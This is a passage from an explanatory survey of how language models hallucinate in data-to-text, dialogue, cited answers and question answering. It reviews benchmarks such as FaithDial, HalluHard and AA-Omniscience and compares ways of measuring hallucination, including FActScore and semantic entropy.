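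Weather remained the hardest kind of data for all the Qwen3 models. Input length does not explain this, since the health inputs were slightly longer on average and produced far fewer errors. But the health inputs have only two columns, whereas a forecast has to combine many quantities that change at the same time.

Song and colleagues mainly wanted to make small models more accurate by training them on texts that a larger model had written about similar data. Their best version of Qwen3-1.7B made fewer errors in total than GPT-4.1 on four of the five kinds of data. Across all five, training cut the model's uncheckable statements from an average of 0.53 per text to 0.05, but it still contradicted the data 1.13 times per text, compared with 0.14 to 0.50 times for the large models. Song and colleagues use "hallucinate" only for uncheckable statements, so by their definition the trained model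 rarely hallucinates, even though it gets facts such as the temperature in a forecast wrong more often than the large models do.

Results are worse when a model has to find something interesting in a table. Onderková and colleagues gave models Wikipedia tables collected from February to May 2025, too recent for the models to have learnt their contents, and asked for one-sentence observations. Some required counting, comparing or finding the highest value. On tables spread evenly across sport, politics, culture and other topics, crowd workers marked 30% of Gemma 3's sentences as incorrect or misleading and 38% of Qwen 2.5's, with Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model in between. One sentence ranked Myanmar second for people missing after an earthquake, but gave it a number equal to the total for all the affected countries.

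Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the old figure of 80% of texts containing an error no longer applies to good models. But even GPT-4.1 averaged about one error for every two texts, which is too many for a medical or financial report that nobody checks.

A model's error rate also depends on how much it attempts. Onderková and colleagues expected the new tables to be harder than those in an older benchmark, which the models could have seen in training. With the same mix of topics, however, people marked 24–36% of the sentences about the new tables as incorrect or misleading, against 35–43% for the old ones. This was partly because the models made simpler statements about the new tables. On the old benchmark they wrote sentences such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", which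 require counting. On the new one they were more likely to write sentences such as "France is in qualifying group D", which a reader could check at a glance.

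## What happens in dialogue?

There are two broad types of dialogue system. Task-oriented systems help users do something specific, such as book a table or choose a hotel. Open-domain systems can talk about anything and are designed to keep users interested.

In a traditional task-oriented system, writing the reply is a small data-to-text problem. One component works out what the user wants, a second decides what to tell them, and a third puts the decision into words. In the hotel example from Ji and colleagues, the third component receives this instruction:

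inform (NAME = pickwick hotel, PRICERANGE = moderate)

The reply should express these two values and no others. A reply that gives the price range as high contradicts the instruction, and one that says the hotel is in San Diego adds to it. Some researchers score replies by their slot error rate, (*p* + *q*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of values in the instruction, *p* is the number the reply omits, and *q* is the number it adds. The San Diego reply omits nothing and adds one value, so its rate is (0 + 1) / 2, or 0.5.

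This score needs an explicit instruction to compare the reply with, but many newer systems use one model for all three jobs and never produce such an instruction. Ji and colleagues point out that these systems could produce extrinsic hallucinations, a possibility that researchers had explored less. In their example, a system for finding hotels in Hong Kong recommends the Raffles Hotel in the Central district, although the hotel is in Singapore and the system's database has no such entry.

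### What a reply can conflict with

An open conversation has no list of values to express, but a reply can still conflict with several things, including the knowledge supplied to the system. The tennis reply does this when it merges Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal into "Roger Nadal". Some systems get their knowledge from a graph, a database in which each fact links a subject to an object. In these systems, swapping the subject or object of a fact is an intrinsic hallucination, and stating a fact that the graph lacks is an extrinsic one.

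A reply can also conflict with earlier turns. A chatbot may give one name when asked "What is your name?" and a different one when asked "May I ask your name?" Researchers called this "inconsistency" long before they called it hallucination, and Ji and colleagues classify it as intrinsic. They suggest that it happens partly because developers often cut off the start of a long conversation to fit the rest into the model. Current models accept much longer inputs, so this cause probably matters less now.

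Some dialogue systems are given a persona to play. The PersonaChat datasets attach descriptions such as "I like to ski" or "I am a high school teacher" to each conversation. A system playing the teacher contradicts its persona if it later claims never to have worked in a school. But the descriptions are only a few lines long and leave out most details, so if someone asks the teacher about breakfast, the system has to make something up.

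Finally, a reply can make false claims about the world. Ji and colleagues consider such claims almost impossible to check in casual chat when the system has no connection to outside sources.

The same sentence can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a program playing the teacher says that it spent last night marking essays, the reply fits the persona but is false of the program. Someone who has chosen to talk to a fictional teacher won't mind, but someone who thinks a real teacher is replying has been deceived.

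### Opinions and small talk

The survey's other tennis reply gives Djokovic's ranking, which a reader could look up, and says the speaker likes him, which no passage about tennis could support. The other speaker had asked for a preference, so a checker that rejects everything the source passage does not support would reject the only part of the reply that answers the question. It would have similar trouble with jokes, sympathy and personal stories.

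An unsupported sentence in dialogue may be an invented fact or ordinary friendliness, so a hallucination rate that counts both is hard to interpret. In a summary, an unsupported sentence is at least suspect.

This problem affects the best-known study of where hallucination in dialogue comes from. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether it came from the datasets or the models. They audited three English datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, in which crowd workers had chatted about a topic with relevant background text in front of them. Two linguists read 200 random replies from each dataset and judged whether each followed from that text alone. They counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations unless the text supported them, and also counted facts from outside the text, even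 true ones.

By this standard, more than 60% of the human replies in every dataset were wholly or partly hallucinated. When crowd workers judged a larger sample of 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the share was 74.4%. The linguists also labelled the purpose of each reply, such as asking a question or giving objective information. Between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, were labelled disclosure, in which speakers reveal their own thoughts, feelings or experiences. Very roughly 25–30% of all replies contained other kinds of hallucination. Some of these were true facts that the speaker happened to know, so the audit does not show that most of the replies were false.

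It does show what a model would learn from them. Dziri and colleagues trained three models on each dataset, and the same two linguists judged 200 replies from each:

- GPT-2, a general pretrained language model
- DoHA, a system built on BART that processes the background text and the conversation separately
- CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added codes that steer it towards objective, supported replies

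The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

| Replies by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people whose replies it was trained on. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the overall rates understate the difference, because 66.0% of GPT-2's replies were wholly unsupported by the background text, compared with only 19.7% of the human replies. People usually mixed the text with chat, so GPT-2 was mostly not using the text as they had.

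CTRL looks far better by hallucination rate on the same dataset, but 42.0% of its replies were "uncooperative", compared with 8.5% of human replies. Most of these copied large chunks of the background text without adapting them to what the other speaker had said. They were faithful to the text but useless as conversation, so they would score well if only hallucination were measured.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify hallucination, including models designed to reduce it. The evidence is strong for GPT-2 but weak for CTRL, where a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance with only 200 replies per sample. They suggest several reasons, such as the random choice of words during generation, but do not test them.

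### Rewriting the training conversations

The same five researchers and two others then corrected one of the datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, to make *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022). In Wizard of Wikipedia, a "seeker" wants to learn about a topic and a "wizard" answers, typically with a Wikipedia sentence to work from. The researchers hired crowd workers to rewrite the wizard's replies so that the facts came from the supplied text. The workers had to paraphrase the text instead of copying it. If the text did not answer the question, the wizard had to admit this and continue the conversation using what the text did contain.

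They define a reply *u* as faithful to the supplied knowledge *K* if and only if some non-empty part Γ of *K* entails it (Γ ⊨ *u*). Γ must be non-empty because a reply has to rest on at least one fact, so workers also expanded vague replies such as "That's nice".

In one conversation, a seeker who is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally replies that it loves to surf and finds it exhilarating. In the corrected version, it says that a virtual bot cannot surf, sympathises with the seeker's fear of sharks and explains what a surfer does.

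The original reply may have been true because a person wrote it, but a program that learns to produce the same sentence will be making a false claim about itself. The correction fixes this, but it goes beyond the formal definition, because a sentence about surfing does not entail that the speaker is a bot. In practice, the workers used a second source, the facts about who was speaking.

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the seeker's remarks. They edited the seeker's remarks mostly because some no longer made sense after the wizard's reply had changed. Three new workers then checked 500 edited replies and judged 94.4% faithful by majority vote, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. The corrected version has about 50,000 utterances in 5,649 conversations.

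Models trained on FaithDial were significantly more faithful, and human judges found their replies more cooperative and engaging. The improvement carried over to CMU-DoG and TopicalChat without further training. Better training conversations helped several kinds of model, which supports the earlier audit's conclusion that the data was partly responsible for hallucination. The results also suggest that replies can be faithful without being as stilted as CTRL's.

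The FaithDial rules suit users who want information, but they would work much less well for a companion chatbot, because its users may want opinions and stories that no document contains.

### Assistants that have to cite their sources

People now ask general-purpose assistants detailed questions, often without supplying any text to base the answer on. To make such answers checkable, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (*HalluHard*, 2026) told models to cite a source for their factual claims and then checked the sources.

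The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the court can allow this testimony. Another language model then reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers.

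For the first three subjects, an LLM judge extracts claims from the answers and looks up the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. For example, one answer cited a real paper on a question-answering test called SimpleQA and described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, however, the answers should not change over time. A judge that only confirmed the paper's existence would have passed the claim.

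Programming answers seldom have citations, so the judge checks them for packages, functions or arguments that do not exist. One such error marks the whole answer as hallucinated, whereas the other columns of this table give the share of claims that failed.

| Model | Average | Legal | Medical | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
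| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

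Search was better at preventing invented references than at keeping claims faithful to real ones. On research questions, it cut Claude's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still included something the cited source did not support. This may be partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited the papers themselves, which would explain some of the gap between the two models.

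Larger models hallucinated less. The full GPT-5 had an average rate of 71.8%, compared with 85.1% for its smallest version. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On legal questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 25.7% at the highest setting, but the low setting produced a lower rate than the medium one. Claude's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

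The test can count true claims as failures, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of what Claude says is false. A claim fails if the cited page does not support it or supports only part of it, and a legal citation fails if it has the wrong year. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, and half of the research questions are about papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judge makes errors too. It agreed with human annotators about content on 87.9% of about 120 claims, all from research questions, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score better.

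### Errors carried into later turns

A model reads its own previous answers as part of the conversation, so a mistake in one answer can affect later ones. On legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their earlier mistakes, and as evidence they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references (about 20%). Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%), and most of the other models tested repeated between 4% and 13%.

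This shows that some errors persist, but it probably doesn't show that they cause most of the rise. At least four in five incorrect references did not reappear, and the model might have made some of the others again even without seeing its earlier answer. But the count would miss any early error that misled the model without reappearing as a reference.

In programming, by contrast, rates fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model less opportunity to invent things. If so, changes in the questions could also raise rates in other domains. The follow-up questions in law had to be specific, and a more specific question may require knowledge the model lacks. To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of the questions, a researcher could correct the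 first answer in half of the conversations, ask the same follow-up questions in both halves and compare the results.

### When the user supplies the falsehood

False information in a conversation sometimes comes from the user. Suppose a user asks for the official height of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist, and the model answers "2,900 metres". The invented height is an extrinsic hallucination. The model has also made the more basic mistake of treating the mountain as real. A check against the conversation alone would not reveal that mistake, because the conversation is part of the model's source and the user's question implies that the mountain exists.

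Fan and colleagues put the Everbriar question to models in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others used the same wording about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models did worse on the real but obscure works, and declined to answer more often when the work was invented.

The researchers' explanation is that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one has left a few. The model can recognise the real title without having learned the details, and a guess has some chance of being right. Bang and colleagues, whose benchmark included the nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, also found that models can identify many invented things.

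That is mildly reassuring, but these were single questions about one unfamiliar name. An invented detail is harder to notice when the details around it are ordinary. In medicine, a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues cite, found language models highly vulnerable to made-up details in clinical cases. In the false-sentence experiments described earlier, leading models also nearly always repeated a wrong fact that the user had supplied about a real subject.

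## What happens in question answering?

An answer may come from a passage the user supplied, web pages the system found, or the model's parametric knowledge. The same answer can be a hallucination in one setting and not in another.

Suppose a town council's leaflet lists a parking permit at £60, but the council raised the price to £75 in April and updated its website. A user asks what a permit costs.

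### Passage, search results or memory

If the user supplies the leaflet and asks for an answer based on it, the leaflet is the source and the faithful answer is £60. An answer of £75 contradicts the leaflet, so it is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. If the user then asks about motorcycles, which the leaflet doesn't mention, the system should answer that the leaflet gives no price for them. Any price in its answer would be an extrinsic hallucination.

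With web search, the system picks its own source. It may find the leaflet, the council's current page or both. An answer of £60 with a link to the leaflet is supported by its source but false, because the user wanted today's price. A checker therefore has to verify both that the cited page supports the answer and that the answer is true. If the system misreads the right page, it needs to read more carefully, but if it accurately repeats an old leaflet, it needs to choose better pages. The system may also answer without searching. Yona and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise its own uncertainty in order to decide when to search.

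When a model answers from parametric knowledge alone, its answer can only be judged by whether it is true. Suppose a question asks for a price, and the right answer is £75. The question can't serve as the source because it contains almost no information about the price. The training data can't either, because they may contain both £75 and £60. An answer of £60 is wrong even if the model learnt it from a real leaflet.

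A model can also reply that it doesn't know. This reply makes no claim about the subject, so it isn't a hallucination, but it doesn't help the user either. Tests of parametric knowledge need a rule for scoring such replies, and published hallucination rates depend heavily on that rule.

### From popular misconceptions to rare facts

TruthfulQA (2021), an early test that influenced later ones, has 817 questions in English, many of which invite a popular misconception as the answer. For *HalluScore*, an Arabic benchmark, Alansari and Luqman (2026) translated some TruthfulQA questions and asked contributors for others about false beliefs, names, numbers and rare facts, as well as questions that nobody can answer. They tried the questions on several models, kept the ones most likely to cause hallucinations, and then added others that they had not tried on any model, for a total of 827. Because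 of this selection, a model's error rate will probably be higher on HalluScore than on ordinary questions.

Yona and colleagues argue that tests of misconceptions and well-known facts can hide how often models hallucinate about obscure facts. SimpleQA (2024) and its revised version, SimpleQA Verified (2025), test models on rare facts instead. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The question is easy to understand and has one short answer, but a model may have seen that answer only a few times in training.

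A grader marks each response to such a question as right, wrong or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model got right, and attempted accuracy is the share it got right among those it tried to answer. A model can raise its attempted accuracy by declining difficult questions, so neither figure is enough alone.

Researchers also combine the two into one score, and the choice of score can change which model ranks higher. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 questions. F1, a summary score used with SimpleQA, equals 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy).

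| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 10 |
| Cautious model | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 | 30 |

F1 is slightly higher for the model with 45 wrong answers than for the cautious model with 10. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the cautious model a much higher score.

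A model that can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong has to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 75 of every 100 questions right and has a realistic but imperfect ability to identify its wrong answers. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% of the answers it gave, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, leaving about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones. They found a similar pattern in published results on SimpleQA Verified, where most leading models rarely declined and made many errors. The models that declined more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, and none did well on both measures.

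Long answers are harder to grade. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so researchers usually split it up and score each claim. The model also has more control over which facts it is tested on. If a user asks where a painter was born, the model has to name a place or decline. In a biography, it can leave out a birthplace it can't supply, and the reader may never notice. A high share of correct claims may therefore partly reflect which facts the model left out.

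A model can also add errors to a correct answer when it writes at length, and scores on one-line answers would not reveal this problem. Alansari and Luqman use a separate label, partial hallucination, for a response that answers the main question but adds fabricated facts. In the HalluHard conversations described earlier, where models wrote long answers with citations, about 30% of the claims by the best model with web search still failed.

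### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of parametric knowledge with 6,000 questions, which an LLM-based system wrote from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks AI models, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the benchmark came out. The company regularly updates the results.

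The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or contained errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, this version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools such as web search.

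Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the measures. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, a model answers *C* correctly, *W* incorrectly and *P* partly correctly, and does not attempt *A*. Then:

- accuracy = *C* / 100
- hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *P* + *A*)
- net score = *C* − *W*

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part, when it fails to give the correct one. Because it leaves out the questions the model got right, it does not measure how many of the model's answers are wrong.

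*GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (bb.lv, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 57% of the original questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. For every 100 questions, it failed to answer 43 correctly, and about 37 of those (86%) were wrong answers. The other 6 were abstentions, possibly with a few partial answers among them.

GPT-5.5 gave 57 right answers for every 37 wrong ones, so the 86% figure does not mean that most of its answers were false. The figure is still a bad result, because it means that GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer when it didn't know the answer. A user who received a wrong answer would usually have had no warning.

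The rate can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. If two models each give 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, but one gets 50 right and the other 80, their hallucination rates are 20% and 50%. The second model is more useful and produces no more false answers, but its rate is higher because its 10 wrong answers are divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right, rather than by 50.

### Current results

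The table shows results on version 1.1 from October to December 2026. The words in brackets are the reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The wrong answers per 100 questions and the two figures marked "about" were calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 67 |
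| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table gives Carbon a rate of 11%, but *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reports 4.2%. The two figures are compatible, because Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Voss doesn't name the setting but describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

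With accuracy of at least 45%, a rate of 4.2% means no more than about two wrong answers per 100 questions. So when Carbon doesn't know a short, obscure fact, it nearly always declines or gives only part of the answer. This is a big change from GPT-5.5, though the two models answered different versions of the test. The rate doesn't measure how much of Carbon's writing is false in general, because the test uses deliberately difficult questions and includes no documents, web pages or long answers. At the high setting, where both figures are available, Carbon left about 37 of every 100 questions without a full answer.

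A low hallucination rate also does not show how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would score 0% on both hallucination and accuracy. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the model with the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small has little room to store rare facts, so its low rate probably reflects frequent abstention.

Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Carbon at its high setting, Fable gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions and about 7 more wrong ones. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so Fable scores higher. Carbon would be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a right answer did good, which is plausible for a question about a drug dose but less so for one in a pub quiz.

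Even for a single model, the rate depends on the questions. On the older question set, Gemini 4 Argon had 50% accuracy and a rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On version 1.1, its accuracy was similar (48%), but its rate fell to 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% (with 63% accuracy) on the older set to 50% on version 1.1. One possible reason is that Argon gave so few wrong answers on the older set that a handful of faulty questions could account for much of its rate. Those questions would have had little effect on the rate for Astra, which gave about 19 wrong answers per 100.

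Argon's accuracy on the older set was also 5 percentage points lower than that of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Declining more often may have lowered its accuracy, as Yona and colleagues would predict, but the two models also differ in other ways. Carbon then answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, but also gave about 3 more wrong answers per 100. It got about 93% of the questions it attempted in full right. The trade-off between knowledge and caution remains, but these models manage it better than the simulated one did.

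### The same question on another day

Each model answers each AA-Omniscience question once. This is enough to compare averages over 3,000 questions, but not to tell whether a model would give the same answer if asked again.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Answering correctly every time is a demanding standard. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, its chance of getting it right 100 times in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it would be about 90%.

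The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such changes in chatbots that the public uses. In 2026 its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they annotated several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

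Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also repeatedly presented outdated information as current, as in the leaflet example, and some described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

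If a chatbot gives conflicting answers on different days and the facts haven't changed, at least one answer must be wrong, even if the reader can't tell which. But a chatbot can also give the same wrong answer every day, and an answer about a policy should change when the policy does. Comparing answers can therefore catch some errors, but it can't replace checking the facts.

Daily testing doesn't show why an answer changed. The model may have sampled different words, its developer may have updated it, or a search may have returned different pages. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models asked about an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight described it as real. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving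 wrong information. The corrections that cited an article probably came from new search results, because a search can find a new article sooner than a model can be retrained on it.

### Answers based on news articles

Chatbots can give unfaithful answers even when they have access to a good source. The BBC and 22 public media organisations in 18 countries gave chatbots access to their content and asked about specific news stories in 14 languages. About 45% of their responses contained errors, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*.

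This figure is the share of all responses with a fault, so it isn't comparable with Carbon's 4%, which excludes questions the model answered correctly. It may also include faults other than hallucination, since a response can misreport an article by omitting something important. The study is from 2025, and newer chatbots may do better. But a model that declines to answer when it lacks a rare fact may still make these errors, because they can come from misreading an article rather than from missing knowledge.

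## How is hallucination measured, and do the measures agree?

Careful human checking is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) spent about $4 to have freelancers check one short biography. Most published hallucination rates therefore come from automatic measures, which can disagree even about a simple answer.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, asked small language models general-knowledge questions. One question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer was just "Melbourne". A model replied with a 19-word sentence that named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria, an Australian state. Everything in the reply is true, but it would count as a hallucination under several of the usual measures.

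### Word overlap

Word-overlap measures compare the answer with a reference text. One of them, F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer) using the same formula as PARENT, the data-to-text score described earlier.

Only one of the 19 words is "Melbourne", so precision is 1/19, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.1. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, is also 0.1. Valjakka and colleagues list earlier studies that counted an answer as correct only if its ROUGE-L score reached about 0.3 or 0.5, so this answer would count as incorrect.

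The score would still be 0.1 if the model had called Melbourne the capital of Queensland, because the reference mentions neither state. With a longer reference, overlap can also give a false statement a high score. "The River Yarra flows through Sydney" shares five of its six words with "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne", so it scores 0.83.

BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can match synonyms. But it can also give a false sentence a high score if the sentence closely resembles the reference.

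### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Suppose the second text is the answer "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria". If the first text is a passage that places the Yarra in Melbourne and calls Melbourne the capital of Victoria, the model should accept the answer. If the first text is only the word "Melbourne", the model should reject the answer, because that word implies nothing about Victoria. It should also reject "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland", so a rejection based on the one-word text doesn't show whether the added detail is true.

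Entailment models can also overlook a small error in a long text. The SummaC method splits the document and the summary into sentences and tests every pair. It keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, then averages these scores. This makes each comparison easier, but a summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two parts of the document may get a low score, because neither part entails it alone.

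### Questions and answers

The question-based method mentioned earlier uses one model to write questions about phrases in the generated text and another to answer them from the source. Its score combines the results for all the questions.

For the Yarra answer, the questions might be "Which city does the River Yarra flow through?" and "Which state is Melbourne the capital of?" An encyclopaedia article could contain both answers, but the one-word reference doesn't contain the second, so the method needs a source with enough detail. It also misses errors that its questions don't cover, and one wrong answer may hardly lower the average if the others match.

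### Atomic claims

Min and colleagues split a text into atomic claims and check each one against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The Yarra answer makes roughly four claims: the river flows through Melbourne, Melbourne is a city, Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, and Victoria is an Australian state. Wikipedia supports all four, so the score is 100%. If the answer said Queensland instead of Victoria, only the claim about the capital would be unsupported, and the score would be 75%.

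For a response *y* that makes the set of claims *A*, the score is:

*f*(*y*) = number of claims in *A* that the knowledge source supports / number of claims in *A*

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well. There were still exceptions, such as a Wikipedia article whose table listed a single award for a film producer's debut while its text mentioned several.

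FActScore excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, and it doesn't penalise omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the share of prompts declined and the number of claims per response alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

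To avoid the cost of human checking, they also built a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems that people had also checked, the best version of the program came within 2 percentage points of the human score, partly because errors cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model combined with a second check, but its overall scores were often less accurate. This was because ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, whereas the smaller model's setup made mistakes in both directions.

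### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the question, the answer, usually a reference, and a prompt that defines hallucination. It can recognise paraphrases and use context, but its verdict depends on the definition. GPT-5-mini marked the Yarra answer as a hallucination when its prompt allowed only claims that the reference supported. It accepted the answer under the same prompt after Valjakka and colleagues cut the answer down to its core.

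A judge can also miss a false detail because it lacks the knowledge to check it. Giving it documents or a search tool may help, as in the tests of cited answers described earlier, but it can still misinterpret the sources.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy doesn't need a reference or a source, but it needs access to the model that wrote the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect outputs.

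The program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy in its simplest form is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If all ten answers name Melbourne, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If five name Melbourne, three Sydney and two Adelaide, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten wrongly name Sydney, the entropy is also 0, so the method misses a falsehood that the model has learnt well enough to repeat every time.

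*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens. But semantic entropy may not work for every model. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found that both it and an LLM judge tended to give correct answers worse scores than incorrect ones. The answers came from four models with only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests testing a detector on the model it will monitor.

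### One test for several tasks

Most measures were first developed for a single task, which made them hard to compare. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 of them on 11 datasets that people had already labelled. Five contained summaries, three contained dialogue replies based on a supplied text, two paired claims with evidence, and one contained paraphrases. None covered data-to-text.

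All the labels were converted to a yes-or-no judgement of whether a text was wholly consistent with its source. A text that added a fact missing from its source was judged inconsistent even if the fact was true, but opinions and small talk didn't count as factual information.

Earlier comparisons had often tested whether a measure ranked systems in the same order as people did, which doesn't show how well it judges a single text. Honovich and colleagues instead used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a measure gives a random inconsistent text a worse score than a random consistent one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The table shows six of the results. The average covers nine datasets, leaving out the two claim-checking ones because the version of SummaC they used had been trained on data from them.

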